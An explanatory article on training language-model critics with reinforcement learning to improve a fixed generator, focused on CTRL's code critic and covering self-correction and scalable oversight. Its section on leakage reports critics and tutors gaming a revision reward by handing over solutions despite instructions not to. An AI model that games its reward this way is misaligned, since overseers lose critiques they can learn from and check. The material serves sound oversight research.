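# Training language-model critics with reinforcement learning to improve a fixed generator without human labels

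## What a critic model is and what "without human labels" means

In research on large language models, a critic is a model that reads another model's answer to a problem and writes feedback on it. The model that writes the answer, and later rewrites it, is the generator; papers also call it the actor, the policy or the task model. Since 2023 researchers have trained critics by rewarding them when their feedback leads the generator to a better answer, so nobody has to write example critiques or grade the ones the critic produces. Much of this work uses a fixed generator, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change while the critic learns. Any improvement in the generator's second answers during training must therefore come from the critic.

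### Answer, critique, revision

Suppose someone asks a generator for a program that returns the median of a list of numbers. The generator writes a program that sorts the list and returns the item in the middle. This works for 3, 5, 9, but for 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 when the median is 2.5. The critic receives the request and the program, and writes that a list of even length has no single middle item, that the program should average the two middle items in that case, and that the program is incorrect. The generator then receives the request, its own program and the critique, and writes a second program, called the revision, that handles both cases. The loop can repeat, and a natural place to stop is when the critic gives a verdict of "correct".

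One way to teach a model to write such critiques is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to produce a set of example outputs when given the matching inputs. Here, the inputs are programs and the outputs are good critiques of them. The drawback of this method is that somebody has to supply the examples.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but it does need a score. The model writes several outputs, each output gets a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The text of a critique is hard to score, but the revision the generator writes in response can be easy to score. For the broken median program, we can sample eight critiques, have the generator revise the program once under each, and run the eight revisions against a set of tests. A critique earns 1 if its revision passes and 0 otherwise. *Teaching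 Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of reward, a revision reward, to train CTRL, a critic for programming problems.

### Judging an answer and helping to fix it

Discrimination is the critic's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Helpfulness is the degree to which the critique leads the generator to a better revision. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate skills, and the median program shows how a critic can have one without the other. The critique "Incorrect, this fails on some lists" gives the right verdict but almost no guidance on how to fix the program. A critic could instead answer every median program with "Incorrect, average the two middle items." This would lead the generator to fix the broken program, but the verdict carries no information because it never changes.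 If the program was already correct, the generator may well break it, for instance by averaging two items even in lists of odd length.

Detecting that kind of damage requires measuring both repairs, the share of all problems that a revision turns from wrong to right, and regressions, the share that it turns from right to wrong. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved in one attempt, so pass@1 after a revision equals the old pass@1 plus repairs minus regressions.

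Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 230 of 1,319 grade-school math problems correctly. When it revised its own answers, it fixed 381 wrong ones and broke 44 correct ones. Pass@1 rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, but this overall gain hides the loss of 19% of the answers that were originally correct.

The same bookkeeping has a consequence for stronger generators. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the fraction of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the fraction of right answers that it breaks. Zhang writes the change in accuracy as

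(1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*.

If *r* is 40% and *h* is 5%, a generator that starts at 50% accuracy gains 17.5 points, but one that starts at 95% loses 2.75 because it has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to break. To break even at 95%, the critic would have to reduce *h* to about 2%. So a useful critic can become harmful as the generator improves, even if *r* and *h* stay the same.

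### Why oversight researchers want critics

Much of the training that makes language models useful depends on people telling good outputs from bad ones. As outputs get longer and more technical, people miss flaws, and training then favors answers that only look right. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully judge unaided. Critics are an obvious candidate because a person who could not find the bug in a long program may still be able to confirm it once a critique points to the line.

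Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tried this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The models predate ChatGPT, and the team trained them only by supervised fine-tuning on human-written material. Hired labelers wrote over 6,000 questions about some 2,000 short texts, along with summaries that answered them, and then wrote critiques of model-generated summaries. The team fine-tuned its models on all these tasks jointly. In the main experiment, labelers looked for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with the help of eight model-written critiques. Some of the summaries were written by the model, some by people trying to write good ones, and some by people who deliberately included a flaw meant to be hard to spot.

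With the critiques at hand, labelers found about 50% more flaws. They found the planted ones 45% of the time, against 27% without help. To check whether labelers were simply accepting whatever the model offered, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to assess the criticisms. These writers judged 71% valid in the assisted condition and 73% in the unassisted one, which is evidence against this. The task took people ten minutes at most and was not very hard for them, so the experiment does not show how much critiques help people with tasks beyond their ability.

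The same paper compares what a model can detect with what it can put into words. The model writes two answers to a question, and one is then selected in two different ways. The first uses the model's own estimate of the probability that each answer contains a flaw. In the second, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the milder criticism is selected. If the probability estimate picks better answers than the critiques do, the model can detect flaws that it does not articulate. Saunders and colleagues found this gap on summaries, and it stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. On artificial tasks, the gap appeared for logic puzzles but reversed for addition and reading-comprehension questions. They also note that a model might guess from the style which labeler wrote a summary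 and mark it down on that basis, without detecting any particular flaw. The finding is still awkward for oversight, because a verdict without a critique gives a person nothing to check.

This approach assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it, and the size of that difference is called the generation-verification gap. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that checking is easier because evaluating one candidate doesn't require searching a vast space of possibilities, as producing a good answer does. *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some direct evidence. Three models checked their own solutions to very hard math problems step by step, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. That bar is lower than it sounds, because a checker that approved every step would judge exactly as many steps correctly as the model had written correctly.

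The gap is not universal, either. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many acceptable answers, producing one of them can be easier than judging a borderline case. In controlled experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that the gap was robust only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

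### Models that correct themselves

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the best-known reports of models improving their answers by rereading them relied on the answer key. The model got another try only if its current answer was wrong, so it could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on grade-school math. Without it, GPT-3.5 slipped to 74.7% after two rounds, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, one round of self-correction took GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 38.1%. Rereading should help if checking an answer is easier than producing one, but Huang and colleagues argue that the models could not tell which of their answers were right, so an instruction to look for problems made them abandon correct answers at least as readily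 as wrong ones.

Some later training changed this. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with a Gemini model that lost 11.2 points on competition math when it revised its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections either failed to help or taught the model to leave its first answer nearly unchanged. Reinforcement learning on the model's own mistakes, with extra reward for progress between the first attempt and the second, turned the loss into a gain of 4.4 points. An answer checker supplied the reward during training, but the model had no access to it afterwards.

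Newer models can often correct themselves without any special training of this sort. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five of them in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) and found the largest gains where answers are easy to check. On logic puzzles that ask for values satisfying a formula, a second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 76% to 94% and removed about two thirds of all errors on average across the five models. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same Claude model changed slightly more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Zhang studied 29 open models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions and in 10 of 28 on grade-school math. The blanket verdict of 2023 no longer holds, but self-correction still goes wrong often enough that it can't be assumed to work on a new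 task.

Training on critique also does not automatically yield a model that can grade its own finished work. *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes a coding model whose training included judging solutions. The model became better at writing code, but having it write ten solutions per problem, critique each one 64 times and keep the one with the most approvals did not improve the results.

### Three meanings of "without human labels"

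Xie and colleagues say they train their critic "without human supervision", and Xi and colleagues say they train theirs "without stronger supervision". Such phrases can mean three different things.

The weakest meaning of "without human labels" is that nobody writes critiques for the critic to imitate. The critics of Saunders and colleagues don't meet this requirement, because they learned from critiques that labelers had written. A further requirement is that nobody scores the critic's output during training. CriticGPT, the code reviewer that OpenAI trained later, doesn't meet this one, because it learned from human feedback. The strongest requirement is that the reward doesn't depend on any human-made ground truth, whether an answer, a test or a label.

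Training with unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one) or answer keys fulfills the first two promises but not the strongest. Once the tests exist, a computer can score revisions without human review. But people wrote the programming problems on which Xie and colleagues trained, and someone had to decide what the right outputs were. People also wrote the math problems and answers that Xi and colleagues used. The critic's training reuses this human labor, which was done earlier for another purpose. In these papers, a check whose result is treated as the truth is called an oracle.

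Relying on answer keys hardly matters for improving a coding model, because tests are plentiful. It matters a lot for oversight, because people most want help with tasks for which nobody can write an answer key, and a critic trained on answer keys has demonstrated its abilities only on tasks that have them.

Two approaches come closer to removing human-made ground truth. For some tasks, a program can generate the problems and check the answers, so people supply a rule once and no labels after that. Saunders and colleagues did this with six-digit addition. The other approach is to use a model as the judge. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trained critics for creative writing with rewards from a larger model, which scored each critique together with the revision it led to. Nobody labels anything during this training, but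 the critic can learn only what the judge can recognize, and any bias in the judge becomes part of the reward.

### Two comparisons

A reported rise in accuracy from 60% to 68% with a critic shows that the critic caused the gain only if two other explanations are ruled out.

When a generator improves after a critique, one possible explanation is that it would have improved anyway, given a second try. Researchers can test this by asking the same generator to improve the same first answer without a critique. In the writing experiments of Kim and colleagues, revision with the trained critic's feedback raised the quality score by 2.78 points, and revision with no feedback raised it by 0.97. About a third of the gain therefore required no feedback. Saunders and colleagues ran this comparison in 2022 and found that critiques beat revision without them only when the model first picked the best of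 several critiques.

A weak first prompt can also make self-correction look more effective than it is. Huang and colleagues reexamined a constrained writing task on which self-correction had reportedly raised scores from 44 to 67. The feedback prompt spelled out requirements that the original prompt had left vague. When they put those requirements into the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

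The other explanation is compute. Producing an answer, a critique and a revision takes about as much compute as producing three answers, and three independent answers are more useful than one because one can take a majority vote. A critic therefore has to do better than independent attempts that use the same compute. In a test by Huang and colleagues, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated math problems, using nine responses per problem, scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine separate responses scored 88.2%. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven prompting methods with voting that used the same number of generated tokens, counting those in critiques. Voting was reliably better in ten of the 36 comparisons and reliably worse in none. The largest model in the study, with 7 billion parameters, scored 66.7% on competition math after three rounds of critiquing and rewriting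 its own answers, and 73.0% by voting with the same number of tokens.

Voting is harder with programs because two correct ones rarely look alike. Papers on code often report pass@k instead, which is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. This assumes there is a way to recognize the attempt that worked. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared repair with fresh attempts on an equal budget and found that repair did not always do better, and was least likely to when the budget was small.

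Mirzaei's models were small, and none had been trained as a critic. He points to earlier work in which a model of about the same size did beat majority voting after being trained as a verifier, and suggests that this training makes checking worth the tokens it uses.

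## CTRL: training a code critic from unit-test results

### Earlier critics for models nobody could retrain

In 2023, researchers could send text to the largest language models, but retraining those models was expensive or impossible. This led to the idea of training only the critic. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) left GPT-3 unchanged and trained a critic less than 1/200 its size. They first fine-tuned the critic on example critiques, then trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The critic's reward depended on how closely GPT-3's revision matched a reference answer.

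One task was to alphabetize lists of words, and GPT-3 alone got 63.7% of the lists exactly right. With a critic trained only to imitate example critiques, this fell to 38.9%. The examples came from a program that introduced errors into sorted lists and described them, and these were not necessarily the errors GPT-3 makes. Reinforcement learning on GPT-3's actual revisions raised the figure to 66.1%, compared with 65.9% for the bare instruction "Improve the answer" and 75.9% for correct critiques. On plans for everyday tasks, the trained critic scored 22.1 for word overlap with reference plans, against 15.8 for the bare instruction. People had written the example critiques for the planning task and for a summarization task, which reused critiques from Saunders and colleagues, so on these two tasks RL4F does not meet even the weakest meaning of "without human labels".

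In *Retroformer*, Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023) did something similar for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, such as searching Wikipedia or moving objects around a simulated house. A 7-billion-parameter model read the record of a failed attempt and wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong. GPT-3 or GPT-4, both frozen, then tried again with the reflection in the prompt. The reward was the score of the new attempt minus the score of the old one. Yao and colleagues turned off random sampling in the frozen model so that a change in score would come mostly from the reflection.

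With GPT-3 as the agent and one retry, the success rate on the household tasks was 97.8%, compared with 76.9% when a model without this training wrote the reflections. On a web-shopping task the training made almost no difference. The reflecting model's prompt also included the score of the failed attempt, which a critic usually doesn't get, so the model could explain the failure without having to detect it first.

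### What CTRL maximizes

CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning) applies the approach to competitive programming, without human-written critiques and without telling the critic whether the program works. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. Xie and colleagues train the critic to maximize the chance that the revision is correct, averaged over the critiques it might write. For a problem *x* and a first answer *y*, that chance is

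*J* = Σ *Q*(*c* | *x*, *y*) × *P*(pass | *x*, *y*, *c*),

where the sum runs over all possible critiques *c*. *Q* is the probability that the critic writes *c*, and *P* is the probability that the generator, having read *c*, writes a revision that passes every unit test. The full objective averages *J* over the training problems and the generator's first answers to them.

Suppose the critic writes one of two critiques of a broken program, each half the time. One leads to a passing revision 80% of the time and the other 20%, so *J* is 0.5. If training makes the critic write the better critique 90% of the time, *J* rises to 0.74.

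Only *Q* depends on the critic's weights. To improve *Q*, the trainer has to send critiques to the generator, collect the revised programs and run them, but it doesn't need the generator's weights or the probabilities it assigns to words. The generator can therefore be a black box, such as a commercial model behind a web interface. In the experiments, the generator was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model with 32 billion parameters, and the critic started as a copy of it, with the same programming knowledge.

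The training problems come from TACO, a collection of 26,443 problems from programming-competition sites such as CodeForces and LeetCode. Xie and colleagues removed duplicates, malformed problems, faulty tests and 47 problems that also appear in their evaluation benchmarks, leaving 18,820. Each problem has a description in ordinary language and a set of unit tests. During training, the tests first provide information for writing example critiques and later determine the reward. After training, the critic receives only the problem and the program.

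### Stage one: critiques written with the test results in view

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time, and the untrained model rarely wrote a critique that led to a working program. On CodeContests, a benchmark of hard competition problems, its critiques repaired 2.3% of all answers and broke 1.8%. The same model wrote far better critiques when it could see the results of running the program, so stage one uses those critiques as training data.

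Xie and colleagues run the first answer on its tests and convert the result into one of four hints:

| Result of running the program | Hint given to the model |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | The program is correct; short, positive feedback is best |
| All tests fail | The program is entirely wrong; short feedback asking for a fresh start is best |
| Some tests pass | A test input, the expected output and the actual output |
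| The program crashes | The code and the error message |

The model writes a critique using the hint but is instructed not to mention it, and a filter discards critiques that do. Xie and colleagues then remove the hint and fine-tune the model on the problem, the program and the critique. They aim to train the critic to write the same critiques without test results as it would with them.

This made the critic better at telling passing programs from failing ones, as one would expect when every example verdict is based on actual test results. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high for a class of programs only if the critic finds most of its members and rarely puts other programs in it. The average F1 over passing and failing programs rose from 61.2 to 68.6. But pass@1 after revision was 8.36%, the same as with the untrained model's critiques. Repairs rose from 2.30% to 3.52% of all problems, but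 regressions rose from 1.82% to 3.03%, which cancelled the benefit.

The separate F1 scores suggest how a critic can get better at judging programs and still break more of the correct ones. The paper reports that after stage one the critic scored 95.5 on passing programs and 41.3 on failing ones, but these labels are almost certainly swapped. Only about 8% of the generator's first answers pass, so a critic that scored 95.5 on passing programs would score nearly 100 on failing ones. With the labels exchanged and a pass rate of 7.88%, the scores imply that the untrained model approved about 66% of correct programs and 19% of wrong ones, while the critic after stage one approved about 37% and 4%. This much harsher judgment raised the critic's average score on a benchmark full of wrong programs, but it also led the critic to call for changes to many programs that worked.

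The hints may also have added to the problem. A model shown a failing test can name the exact input that makes the code fail. A critic trained to write such critiques, but no longer shown the test, has to guess the input and will state its guess just as definitely.

### Stage two: paying for revisions that pass

Stage two drops the example critiques and trains the critic on the revision reward, which is 1 if the revision passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

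This signal is noisy because both the critique and the revision are sampled at random. The critic could write an enormous number of critiques of a given program, of which training samples only a few, and the generator could respond to each critique in many ways. If a good critique gives the generator a 30% chance of success, it will still receive a reward of 0 for 70% of single revisions. A poor critique sometimes receives a reward of 1 because the generator happened to find the bug itself. Xie and colleagues describe the variance of the training signal as proportional to the number of possible critiques times the number of possible revisions.

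A common remedy is to compare each reward with the expected reward. PPO estimates the expected reward with a value network, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from the text written so far. Xie and colleagues tried PPO first, but the value network's predictions were noisy and unstable. They say this is because a critique's success depends on its accuracy, completeness and tone together, which makes it hard to learn which part of the text earned the reward. PPO had worked for both earlier systems, but their rewards gave partial credit where possible, which may be easier to predict than a single pass or fail.

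CTRL instead uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does away with the value network. For each program, the critic writes a group of eight critiques and the generator revises once under each. The average reward of the group then serves as the expected reward. Each critique gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If two of the eight critiques lead to passing programs, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful critique then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each unsuccessful one gets about −0.58. Training makes every word of the successful critiques more likely and every word of the unsuccessful ones less likely, without identifying which sentences helped. A successful critique gets a larger advantage when fewer critiques succeed, so if only one of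 the eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

When all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program. This happens with problems the generator can't solve and with programs it would fix whatever the critic wrote. Correct programs still contribute to training if some critiques lead the generator to break them. The reward has no separate term for these regressions, but it penalizes them heavily when they are rare among the eight revisions. For example, if six critiques leave a working program intact and two lead the generator to break it, the six each get an advantage of +0.58 and the two each get −1.73.

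GRPO caps the effect of any single update, and a penalty discourages the critic from drifting too far from a reference version of itself. Each critique gets only one revision, so a good critique can still lead to a bad revision by chance. This randomness averages out over many groups, since Xie and colleagues sampled four first answers for every problem and went through the whole problem set twice.

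### Results after one revision

The generator was the same in every row of this comparison on CodeContests. All figures are percentages of all problems.

| Feedback to the generator | Pass@1 | Repairs | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Raw test output | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Critique from the untrained model | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critique from the untrained model, with test output in view | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
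| Critique from GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Critique from CTRL after stage one | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critique from CTRL after stage two | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

The trained critic was given no test results but did as well as the untrained model that was given them. Raw test output helped much less than a critique based on it, probably because an error message shows that a program is wrong but not how to fix it.

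About two thirds of the improvement from stage one to stage two came from breaking fewer correct programs, and the rest from repairing more wrong ones. This fits the F1 scores if their labels are swapped: after stage two, the critic approved about 63% of correct programs, up from 37%, and about 10% of wrong ones, up from 4%. Average F1 rose only from 68.6 to 69.1. Reinforcement learning seems to have raised the critic's threshold for objecting more than it improved the critic's ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones.

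The comparison doesn't include a revision without feedback, so it can't show how much of the gain from 7.88% to 11.76% a second attempt alone would have produced. The untrained model's critiques are a reasonable substitute, because the generator goes through the same steps with a critic of the same size. Training improved the result by 3.4 points over those critiques. The gains were smaller on easier benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, pass@1 was 30.5% for first answers, 32.1% with the untrained model's critiques and 33.2% with CTRL's. On MBPP+, which tests basic programming, the three figures were 77.8%, 77.8% and 78.8%. Xie and colleagues also ran the critic for several rounds and used it to grade answers on the JudgeBench benchmark.

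The stage-two reward does not measure the accuracy of the critic's verdict. Xi and colleagues later argued that a reward based only on revisions makes critics either too cautious or too aggressive. *RefCritic* (2025) describes a math critic that is also rewarded for accurate judgments.

### Paying the critic to give the answer away

Another weakness of the revision reward is that it depends only on whether the revised program passes the tests, not on how the critique helped. A critic could earn the full reward by solving the problem itself and writing the finished program under "improvement suggestions" for the generator to copy. Researchers who train tutoring models call this leakage.

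CTRL's prompt includes the instruction "Do NOT provide direct solutions", but the reward does not enforce it. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the critic violated this instruction, or how much of each revision the generator copied from the critique. One of their sample critiques concerns a puzzle about numbers in a circle, where the program must decide whether a list of which neighbors are equal and which are unequal is consistent. The critique contains no code, but it instructs the generator to use a union-find structure (a standard way to keep track of which items belong together), describes how to process each pair of neighbors, and ends with the check that gives the answer. A competent programmer could write the program from this description without seeing the original attempt.

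Programs revised under CTRL's critiques were also less similar to the first attempts than programs revised under the untrained model's critiques, averaging 0.31 rather than 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic recommends major restructuring when a program needs it, but the same difference would appear if the critic were supplying its own algorithm. Having the trained critic solve the problems itself would be a simple way to help separate these explanations, but the paper does not include this test. If the critic's own pass@1 had risen to around 12%, much of the benefit could come from its having become better at programming and passing on its solutions.

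This matters little to someone who only wants working programs, but it matters for oversight, because a person reading the critique needs to learn what is wrong with the answer and a replacement program doesn't tell them that. It also limits how much such a critic can help a generator that is better at the task, since the critic's own solutions would be worse than the ones they replaced.

Tutoring experiments give the most direct evidence of what models learn from this kind of reward. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter tutor. The tutor discussed a math problem with a frozen student model, which then tried the problem several times with the conversation still in its context. The tutor's reward was the share of attempts that were correct. This is CTRL's setup with a longer conversation. According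 to a separate judge model, the tutor gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations before training and in 89.5% after training on the student's success alone. Tutors trained with little or no penalty for giving away solutions often stated the solution or left only a trivial step, such as adding 2 and 3, even when prompted not to.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues then subtracted a penalty whenever judge models flagged the tutoring for giving away the answer or for other faults. A large penalty reduced leakage to 5.4% of conversations. The improvement in the student's success rate also fell, from 36.2 percentage points to 21.2, but was still nearly twice the untrained tutor's 11.3. Much of the reward had come from handing over answers, but the tutor could earn a substantial part without doing so. It is unknown whether the split is similar for code critics. A whole program is longer than a numerical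 answer and harder to get right, so a critic may earn less reward by supplying one to copy.

An instruction not to give solutions can work when no reward encourages the critic to give them. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 criticize the work of frozen coding agents as they fixed bugs in real software projects. When the prompt allowed detailed critiques, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines of its final code from the critic in 23 of 50 cases. When the prompt asked for high-level guidance only, this happened in 1 of 50. The copying was effective. An agent based on Qwen3-32B fixed 8.8% of bugs alone, 26.8% with high-level critiques and 40.6% with detailed ones. Gandhi and colleagues later trained small critics on example critiques and on preferences between critiques, so their results don't show what a revision reward would have done. But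 copied lines are easy to count, and the same measure would work just as well for CTRL.

Later researchers who used the revision reward have not always checked whether the feedback gives away the answer. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train small models that advise commercial ones, with a reward based on the commercial model's final output. In one version the advisor first sees an attempt at the task, so it is effectively a critic. On a set of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. Asawa and colleagues don't report how often the advice included the amount of tax due.

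One way to discourage leakage is to stop it from raising the reward. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) did this in *The Assistance Dilemma* by testing the student on a new variant of the problem and hiding everything the tutor had said, leaving only the student's own notes. The tutor still gave away the answer to the original problem in 61% of conversations. They explain this by saying that training doesn't remove a habit that doesn't lower the reward. When they added a fixed penalty for any conversation with a factual error or a given-away solution, the figure fell to 31%, while the student's measured gain stayed about the same. The comparison used one training run per condition with a 4-billion-parameter model.

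Changing the test problem would be awkward for a critic like CTRL, which is meant to fix the particular program it is shown. A fixed penalty would be easier to adopt. A revision that passes its tests would get no reward if the critique already contained the solution. But someone would have to decide how much of an algorithm a critique may spell out, and the union-find example shows how hard that is.

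## CTRL in use: repeated revision, a stronger generator and grading answers

CTRL's training rewards the critic for a single revision by one generator, Qwen2.5-Coder. After training, Xie and colleagues ran the critic for up to five rounds of revision, paired it with GPT-4o, and had it grade answers to questions, most of them unrelated to programming. The largest gains they claim come from these tests.

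### A two-state model of repeated revision

Xie and colleagues describe repeated revision as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. An answer is either right or wrong. Each revision keeps a right answer right with probability p_cc, and turns a wrong answer right with probability p_cw. If a_n is the share of right answers after n rounds, then

a_(n+1) = a_n × p_cc + (1 − a_n) × p_cw.

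The share stops changing when one more round leaves it where it was. Writing *a* for that level gives *a* = *a* × p_cc + (1 − *a*) × p_cw, and solving for *a* gives

*a* = p_cw ÷ (1 − p_cc + p_cw).

This formula doesn't include the accuracy of the first answers, so a generator's accuracy moves towards the long-run level whether it starts above or below it. In the earlier example with 40% repairs and 5% breakage, the long-run level is 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or 89%, which is why the generator that started at 50% gained and the one that started at 95% lost.

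Before training anything, Xie and colleagues used the chain in a simulation that started with 10% of answers right. A "strong" critic had a p_cc of 0.9 and a p_cw of 0.3, which gives 75% right answers in the long run. A "weak" critic had 0.7 and 0.15, which gives 33%. An error-prone judge then picked one answer from all the attempts. Revision with the strong critic and a poor judge did better than independent attempts with a good judge, which they take as a reason to put resources into critiques.

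### Predicted and measured gains

The results on CodeContests provide estimates of the chain's probabilities. The generator's first programs passed 7.88% of the time. One round with the trained critic fixed the programs for 4.73% of all problems and broke them for 0.85%. The repairs were 4.73 ÷ 92.12 of the wrong programs, so p_cw is about 0.051. The regressions were 0.85 ÷ 7.88, or about 11%, of the correct programs, so p_cc is about 0.89.

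CTRL's critic is therefore about as unlikely to break correct programs as the strong critic in the simulation, but it fixes incorrect ones at a sixth of the strong critic's rate and a third of the weak critic's. The simulation gives little evidence of how CTRL would compare with independent attempts.

The next table compares the chain's predictions with what Xie and colleagues measured. Figures are percentages of all problems, and the last two columns compare the latest program with the first.

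| Rounds | Pass@1 predicted | Pass@1 measured | Repairs | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 7.88 | – | – |
| 1 | – | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 14.18 | 7.27 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 17.8 | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

The chain's long-run level is 32%, but the measured figures look set to level off far below that. The chain is wrong because it gives every wrong program the same chance of repair in every round. In reality, the generator can solve some problems and not others, and the first round repairs many of the easy ones. Suppose a revision succeeds half the time on a tenth of the failed problems and never on the rest. The first round then repairs 5% of the wrong programs, the second repairs 2.6% of those that remain, and the third 1.4%. The measured rates are similar, at about 5.1%, 2.9% and 1.0%, after subtracting any repairs that a later round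 undid.

The chain also overestimates how often revision breaks right programs. It predicts that 3.1% of all problems would go from right to wrong after five rounds, but the measured figure is 0.85%, the same as after one round. This stability is the trained critic's clearest advantage when revision is repeated. The untrained model's critiques break about 23% of right programs in the first round, and the chain predicts a long-run pass@1 of only 9.8% with that critic. The measured pass@1 was 9.21% after five rounds, compared with 12.48% with GPT-4o as the critic. GPT-4o's critiques repaired fewer programs than CTRL's (7.03% of all problems against 9.21%) and broke more (2.42% against 0.85%).

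Extra rounds of revision helped only on the hard benchmark. With the trained critic, pass@1 on LiveCodeBench was 33.21% after one round and 33.39% after five, and on MBPP+ it fell from 78.84% to 78.68%.

### When to stop

Revision ends when the critic's verdict is "correct" or when the rounds run out. The verdict therefore helps decide whether a program is revised again, although the training reward never scores it directly. If the critic rejects a correct program, the generator has to revise it and may break it. An incorrect program gets no further revision once the critic approves it.

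The F1 scores discussed earlier imply that the trained critic approves about 63% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. Most correct programs therefore leave the loop at the first critique and can't be broken by later rounds, which helps explain why regressions stay flat. Only about 35% of the programs the critic approves at the first critique are correct, because wrong programs outnumber correct ones by almost twelve to one on CodeContests.

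The critic also slightly reduces the number of later repairs by approving some wrong programs early. If it approved another tenth of the remaining wrong programs in every round, the repair rate would fall from 5.1% to about 4.2% by the third round. The measured rate was 1.0%, so most of the decline must come from the difficulty of the problems.

A stopping rule can also fail completely without anyone noticing. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a prompting method in which a model judges its own answer and tries again only if it finds the answer wrong. His smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged itself correct on all 300 questions, so it never made a second attempt. The accuracy figures didn't reveal this, and Reflexion even looked efficient because a single attempt takes little compute.

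### GPT-4o as the generator

Xie and colleagues next paired the critic with GPT-4o, a generator not used in its training. The table shows pass@1 when GPT-4o writes and revises the programs.

| Critic | Rounds | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 0 | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 1 | 20.24 | 35.36 | 76.67 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 5 | 19.52 | 35.54 | 76.08 |
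| GPT-4o | 1 | 20.97 | 34.82 | 77.41 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 20.61 | 35.18 | 76.61 |
| CTRL | 1 | 23.03 | 33.39 | 77.83 |
| CTRL | 5 | 25.45 | 34.11 | 77.94 |

On CodeContests, the trained critic helped GPT-4o improve its programs, even though GPT-4o solved more than twice as many problems as the model the critic was trained from. GPT-4o's critiques of its own programs brought no improvement. Xie and colleagues present this as evidence for scalable oversight, since a weaker model is improving a stronger one's work.

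The other two benchmarks don't support that reading. On LiveCodeBench the untrained critic did better than the trained one after one round and after five. The percentages are consistent with 112 problems run five times, so the two-point gap after one round amounts to about two problems per run. That gap is too small to show that training made the critic worse, but there is no sign that training helped. On MBPP+ the trained critic changed pass@1 by less than 0.3 points. These benchmarks are also a poor test of whether a weak critic can help a strong generator, because GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder start almost level on them, at 32.3% and 30.5% on LiveCodeBench and 77.7% and 77.8% on MBPP+.

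The two-state chain gives a rough idea of how strong a generator this critic could help. With GPT-4o on CodeContests, the first round of revision repaired 6.3% of wrong programs and broke 12.4% of right ones. At those rates, the share of correct programs would settle at about 34% in the long run. If the same rates held for a generator that already solved half of the problems, revising with the critic's feedback would lower its accuracy.

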